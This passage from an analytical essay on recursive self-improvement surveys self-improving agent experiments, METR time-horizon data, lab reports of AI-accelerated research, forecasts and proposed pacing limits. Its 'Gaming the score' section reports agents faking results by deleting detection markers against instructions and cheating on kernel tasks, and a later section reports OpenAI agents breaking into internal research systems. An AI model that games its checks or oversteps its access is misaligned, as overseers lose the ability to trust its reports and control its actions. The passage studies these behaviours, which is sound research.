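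The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. On two of them, though, the version from step 47 did better, so the second half of the run brought losses as well as gains.

One way to favour agents that are better at making improvements is to judge each agent by its descendants instead of its own score. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that does this, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. This method fits the logic of an intelligence explosion better than picking the best programmer does, because an explosion depends on the successors each version produces.

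### Loops that change the model too

In all these experiments, the abilities of a fixed language model limited what better code could achieve. *The Trinity* (2026) reports four rounds of improvement to an agent whose model also stayed fixed. The first round brought the largest gains, and the other three together added 9.4 points on the benchmarks the agent learned from and 6.4 points on new ones. This is broadly what Ord expects when the model stays the same.

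A plateau of this kind would not show that a full loop would also level off, because a full loop would replace the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests how much this might matter. With the original agent's code, a newer language model solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks, slightly fewer than the old model. With the evolved code, it solved 59.5%, compared with 50% for the old model, so the newer model improved the score only when the code had improved too. Improvements do not always reinforce each other like this. The code that had evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two other models by only about one point.

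A few experiments have changed both the model and the code around it. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent first rewrote this code, which raised its score on a test of factual knowledge from 82% to 85%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, and the score rose to 88%. In the paper's experiments, gains on the target benchmark sometimes came with losses elsewhere.

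虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which a model edits its own weights, the numbers that training normally sets. A model with 27 billion weights gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, and improved for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models either gained nothing or got worse. If self-editing works only above a certain level of ability, its failure in weak models is poor evidence that it would fail in strong ones.

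*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trains groups of agents on their own joint work. Because noise makes it easy to mistake luck for progress over several generations, the paper counts a run as recursive only if every new generation beats the last on unseen tasks. It also warns that each generation may learn less than the one before.

| System | What changes | Rounds | Result | Pattern of gains |
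|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | 80 | 20% to 50% | Irregular, with some setbacks |
| AIDE² | Agent's code | 99 | 0.703 to 0.778 | Successes rarer after the first two |
| The Trinity | Agent's code and training tasks | 4 | 6.4 points on new benchmarks after round 1 | Largest in the first round |
| RSI-Env | Code, then model | 2 | 82% to 88% | Equal |
| Self-editing model | Model weights | 8 | 6.6 points | Gains in all eight rounds |

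None of these runs shows gains that clearly grow from round to round. Wen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Systems can keep useful changes, and in limited settings they get better at producing further useful changes, but nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration.

However, the scores may hide some acceleration, because a percentage cannot exceed 100 and the last points are usually the hardest to gain. In RSI-Env, the first three-point gain eliminated a sixth of the agent's errors, and the next eliminated a fifth of the rest. By that measure the gains grew slightly, but two rounds are far too few to establish a trend.

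### AI that speeds up the training of AI

A self-improvement loop can also include the training process. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google's AI laboratory, keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). The system can change the programs but not the language model or the evaluator.

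Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication routine that Gemini, the company's language model, relies on. The routine became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped shorten the training of its successors.

The feedback was real but weak. Judging by the two percentages, the routine accounted for only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. The speed of the work may matter more, since days of automated experiments replaced weeks of effort by experts. AlphaEvolve has since moved into regular use. According to daily.dev, it has also improved circuit designs for Google's next generation of AI chips, which extends the feedback to hardware.

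In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler system that anyone with a suitable chip could run. An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *autoresearch* (2026) describes its design. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else.

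According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, an AI agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. The largest single gain in one overnight session came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. The agent also noticed that part of the model lacked a standard protection against overfitting, an omission that skilled researchers had overlooked for months.

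The agent did not improve itself, because the language model that ran the experiments stayed the same. The small model it improved could not have taken over the research. Critics also objected that Karpathy had largely rediscovered AutoML, methods that laboratories have used for years to search for better model designs (Fortune, 2026). Those methods mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary search, whereas Karpathy's agent can read papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy replied that some of the older methods were not nearly as powerful. If the critics are right, automated search has already contributed to the recent trend in AI, and more of it need not break that trend.

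The first runs did not find all the possible gains. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* describes a later system that worked on a benchmark based on the same task. It improved on the previous best score by about 2.8%, enough to reach the same quality 1.3 times as fast. To tell whether such gains are getting harder to find, we would need to know how much computing power each system used in its search.

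### Gaming the score

These loops keep whatever raises a score, including changes that raise it without doing the job. Researchers saw this in the Darwin Gödel Machine when they tried to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote out invented test results instead of running the tests. They scored each agent on how well it avoided the fault. One agent got a perfect score after two changes by removing the markers used to detect invented results, although it had been instructed not to. The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

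AIDE² tries to prevent this by grading each agent on data that the agent never sees. The researchers also measured how often its agents cheated on a separate task, writing fast routines for AI chips. The rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Self-improvement does not necessarily make cheating worse, but a system that cheats on nearly a third of these tasks still needs careful checking.

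虎嗅网 cites a study in which checking accounted for between 75% and 94% of the total cost of self-improvement. Like testing in the laboratory example, checking could slow the rest of the loop.

Automatic scoring also limits what the experiments can cover. Recursive chose problems with clear measures, little random variation and evaluators that it could protect against cheating. Much of AI research, such as choosing which question to study, can't be scored quickly. Good results on scorable problems may therefore overstate how much of the full loop AI can run.

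### Comparisons with human developers and researchers

Trials with people measure how much AI adds to human work. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, as Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, and they had substantially overestimated how much it would help them.

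METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

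AI seems to have gone from slowing the original group down to speeding it up, but both of the later intervals include zero effect. The second trial probably also understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR considers the results only very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

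*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger effects within the same data. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% for the tasks on which developers had expected AI to save the most time, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The reanalysis cannot include tasks that developers never submitted.

An 18% saving would not change the pace of AI research much. In the earlier example of a laboratory that spends 30 days of a 60-day cycle devising and coding changes, it would shorten the cycle to about 55 days. But the trials used the tools of 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. They also tested people working with AI rather than AI working alone, as a full loop would require.

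The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a rough comparison between human and AI ideas. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) examined the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, though one of the agents discovered that a setting in the program had no effect, a bug people had missed for months.

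By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas account for a 21-fold speed-up, and deep ideas for only about another 1.5-fold. An AI that produced only modest ideas, but enough of them, could therefore speed up this kind of work considerably. However, some of the early gains came from adopting techniques that other researchers had already developed, and a third of the later records relied on newly invented ideas. An AI at the frontier would have fewer existing techniques to borrow.

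Four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people, and METR found these records similar to other recent entries. Nobody knows how much the human partners guided the agents, how many attempts failed, or how much computing power the agents used. In a separate analysis of AI's contributions to such problems, METR (2026) says that people mostly report successes. A fairer test would start AI agents from an old record and measure how much time and money they need to match the progress people made from the same point. METR suggests running this test on the speedrun, with much larger computing budgets than anyone has publicly tried.

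## What AI laboratories and forecasters have recorded

The fullest test of recursive self-improvement so far is under way at the companies that build AI. If improvement speeds up as the improvers get better, these companies' progress should have accelerated as AI took over more of the work. Three leading laboratories have published figures on this, and the figures conflict.

### The time-horizon series

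The best-known record of AI progress is METR's series of time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the measure because ordinary test scores give little idea of how much real work an AI could do. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and security tasks and records how long they take. Each AI attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as tasks take people longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

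METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person.

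In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time on the original 170 tasks | Doubling time on the revised 228 tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold on both |
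| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold or 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold or 17-fold |

The table's rows show that newer models improved much faster than the long-run average. Its columns show that changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, with little change in the models. METR had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

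By November 2026 the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A forecast that extended the seven-month doubling trend would have been far too low.

However, 3.6 months is 110 days, which is no faster than the rate since 2024 in the table. Growth in the series seems to have sped up around 2024 and then continued at the new rate. At OpenAI, researchers were still making only modest use of AI agents at the start of 2026, so growth sped up before AI did much of the research. The large increase in AI's share of the work during 2026 did not visibly speed it up again. Because the task sets differ, the comparison could hide a moderate acceleration, but probably not a dramatic one.

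### How far the horizons can be trusted

The longest horizons depend on few human timings. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes so little because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the time between doublings the same. An error that grows with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler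 could not rule that out. For example, METR might have hired more skilled people for the harder tasks.

A minute of human time may also not always represent the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4 at under four minutes in 2023 and a leading model of early 2025 at an hour, so models passed through this easier range at about the time the curve bent. This uneven difficulty may explain part of the bend, but the later growth from one hour to 27 hours is harder to explain this way.

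A more serious limitation is that METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check. Laboratories can train AI on such tasks by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR's November update included some tasks of that kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so this weakness could hold back the full loop even while the horizon keeps doubling.

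The technologist Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these horizons with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google employees give to AI. The task lengths he infers from benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

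The gap is probably real, since tasks at work are vaguer than METR's and draw on unwritten knowledge. But the 80% threshold may exaggerate it. If a fifth of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an idea that cannot work, AI never reaches 80% at any length, however capable it is. A constant gap would also leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam's evidence of slower growth therefore matters more than the size of the gap, though it covers only four months.

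### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how AI has changed its researchers' work. Before June, the company's AI agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

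These figures measure effort, and an agent can run all day without achieving anything. The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure of output. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI says its overall progress will probably rise more slowly than these numbers, because the work that AI does worst will become the bottleneck.

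A second set of measurements followed in November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. This unevenness, which can't be seen in an average success rate, could create the kind of bottleneck OpenAI expects.

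Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and more investment in its organisation.

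In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported. The two statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be keeping the index on its earlier trend without pushing it above that trend, just as growing numbers of engineers kept Moore's law going. The index may also not yet have reflected the most recent gains. It is better evidence than the interview, because an executive cannot observe how fast the same models would have improved without self-improvement.

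### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

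Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

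When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR offered two explanations with opposite implications. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of its apparent acceleration unreal, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The lower figure also fits Google DeepMind's report better, since averaging across developers would dilute a jump at one company.

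Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that the speed-up was a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already passed its early warning threshold in July.

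In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company's safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

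Suppose a company's progress goes from 10 points a year to 20 and stays there. That breaks the old trend, but the new trend is also a straight line. In an intelligence explosion, the rate would have to keep rising, soon reaching 40. About a year of data from one company can show that the rate has changed, but it can hardly show whether the rate is still rising.

METR's graph may not show a simple change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew the graph and suggested a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, together with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Such a jump would come from building a bigger model, which companies did long before AI could help them. METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change of slope, so this reading makes the acceleration smaller but does not remove it.

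### Other causes of faster progress

Reinforcement learning is the main rival explanation for the bend of 2024. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the tenfold yearly growth to laboratories rapidly increasing the computing power they use for this kind of training, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of the total. If a laboratory's total computing power grows fourfold a year, and the part used for reinforcement learning grows tenfold a year from 1% of the total, that share multiplies by 2.5 each year and reaches almost 100% after five years. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total, which is fourfold a year.

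This account explains both when the bend occurred and why it is concentrated in tasks with checkable answers. The slowdown it predicts had not appeared by November 2026, perhaps because reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or because AI's own contribution was starting to replace it. The next year or two of data should help to separate these explanations, since only the second allows the pace to hold after the share stops rising.

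Another candidate is the feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which leads to better models. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. This loop depends on customers and chip factories, and would work even if AI did none of the research.

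Todd also shows how a total's growth rate can rise even when each part grows at a constant rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold a year and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. A graph of the best AI available from any company can steepen for the same reason when a faster-growing company takes the lead.

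Surveying staff does not settle how much AI speeds up their work. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's survey of its own staff, partly because few people had answered and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR's first trial with software developers had already found that people judge this badly.

### Scoring the forecasts

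In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he had still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

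People often underestimate even steady exponential growth, so forecasts that turn out too low do not by themselves show that a trend has broken. The outcome also has to exceed the trend. The table therefore includes two extrapolations from METR's horizon of 50 minutes in March 2025.

| Forecaster or method | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Contest forecasters, 2021 | 12.7% on the MATH test by June 2022 | 50.3% |
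| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| Superforecasters, in Todd's review | $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Horizon doubling every seven months | 6 hours by November 2026 | 27 hours |
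| Horizon doubling every four months | 27 hours by November 2026 | 27 hours |

The first row comes from a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised, and the next two from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

Extrapolation beat judgement only for forecasters who extended the right part of the curve, and they had to judge that the recent models mattered more than the old ones. In early 2025, the newest models fitted a doubling of the time horizon every four months. Extending that trend gave a forecast that was almost exactly right, though partly by luck, given the uncertainty in the horizons. Extending the longer record, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, looked safer because it used more data, but the resulting forecast was too low by a factor of more than four.

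The forecasting errors do not clearly grow as AI does more of the research. One of the largest is the first in the table, where forecasters expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. AI did almost none of its own research in 2021 and 2022, so large errors can arise without self-improvement. The four-month extrapolation stayed accurate while AI's share of the work rose fastest.

Anthropic's index is the exception, since extending its slope from before October 2025 would have predicted only about half of the following year's gain. Forecasts based on judgement also did poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these questions closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also judges a twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a 2025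 scenario in which AI research accelerates into an intelligence explosion. Naam considers the same scenario far too fast, because its task lengths are more than a hundred times those measured inside OpenAI and Google. They are assessing different parts of the scenario, and the pace of progress on benchmarks can be ahead of it while the usefulness of AI at work is behind.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

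In 2021, Yudkowsky debated two rival theories of progress with Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. Christiano expects even very fast progress to be fairly smooth. He thinks that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will have built a slightly worse one that already has large effects, because there is so much money to be made along the way. He had earlier made this view precise by predicting that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

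Christiano's forecast also departs from the old trend, since even a four-year doubling would be several times faster than the economy's growth so far. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much warning there will be. Yudkowsky thought smooth graphs mostly track what people have chosen to measure and do not show when an important new ability will arrive. He argued that human abilities had jumped far past those of chimpanzees without a matching jump in the underlying biology.

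Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to identify a near-term event they disagreed about. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest in the subject for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

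Yudkowsky won, but this is weak evidence for his wider view. Both had thought the event unlikely, but he had given it about twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who began undecided between them should now favour him by about two to one. The bet also tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, not how smoothly. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold, although they took far longer than contestants are allowed. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had scored 100%. The best scores in the three years were thus 28, 35 and 42, a rise of seven points each year, although the problems and the systems were different each time. On this small record, Yudkowsky was closer about the speed of progress and Christiano about its smoothness.

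### What experts expect

In several surveys, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers who had published at leading conferences about an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to this argument, if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 29% of those who answered thought the argument likely or very likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and half thought it unlikely. Most respondents in 2022 and 2023 also gave it no more than an even chance.

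METR's twofold speed-up at Anthropic shows that research can begin to accelerate well before AI does nearly all of it. This does not refute the sceptics in these surveys, because they were judging a tenfold speed-up.

The researchers' past forecasts are a reason to treat their answers with caution. In the 2022 survey, their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date had moved 13 years closer, to 2047, which suggests that the earlier answers had little solid evidence behind them. Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how growth behaves when AI takes over the building, which nobody had experienced when the surveys took place.

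### Limits that people may choose

The limits described so far, such as scarce computing power and tasks that AI does badly, are ones that the laboratories encountered in their work. In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began to propose deliberate limits. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes for a slowdown.

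In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let governments block dangerous training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

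The waiting period would set a minimum generation time, the variable that Ord found decisive. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds of major improvement a year, however fast the AI works. If each round made AI 50% more capable, capability would grow at most five- to elevenfold a year, compared with about 130-fold for monthly rounds. But the rule limits only the number of rounds, so a laboratory could still make each one larger. It could also improve its models in many steps, each too small to count as "much stronger".

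Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on the level of capability instead, according to The Next Web. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Capability would then rise in steps, with each pause lasting as long as the safety work takes. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting it would also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

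OpenAI has already imposed such limits on a small scale. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into its own research systems, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In August it restricted its strongest class of models, called Astra, to more secure computers. Within a week, Astra models were using 59% less computing power for reinforcement learning. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Limiting one kind of model may therefore redirect research more than slow it, unless the limit also covers how the laboratory uses the spare computing power.

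Modis expects societies to restrain dangerous growth, often without planning to, and these proposals would do so deliberately. Unlike a shortage of chips or ideas, such rules can be lifted by choice, and one company or country may follow them while another does not. If they take effect and the curves flatten, the flattening will reflect a political decision, and the curves will no longer show how fast self-improving AI could have advanced.
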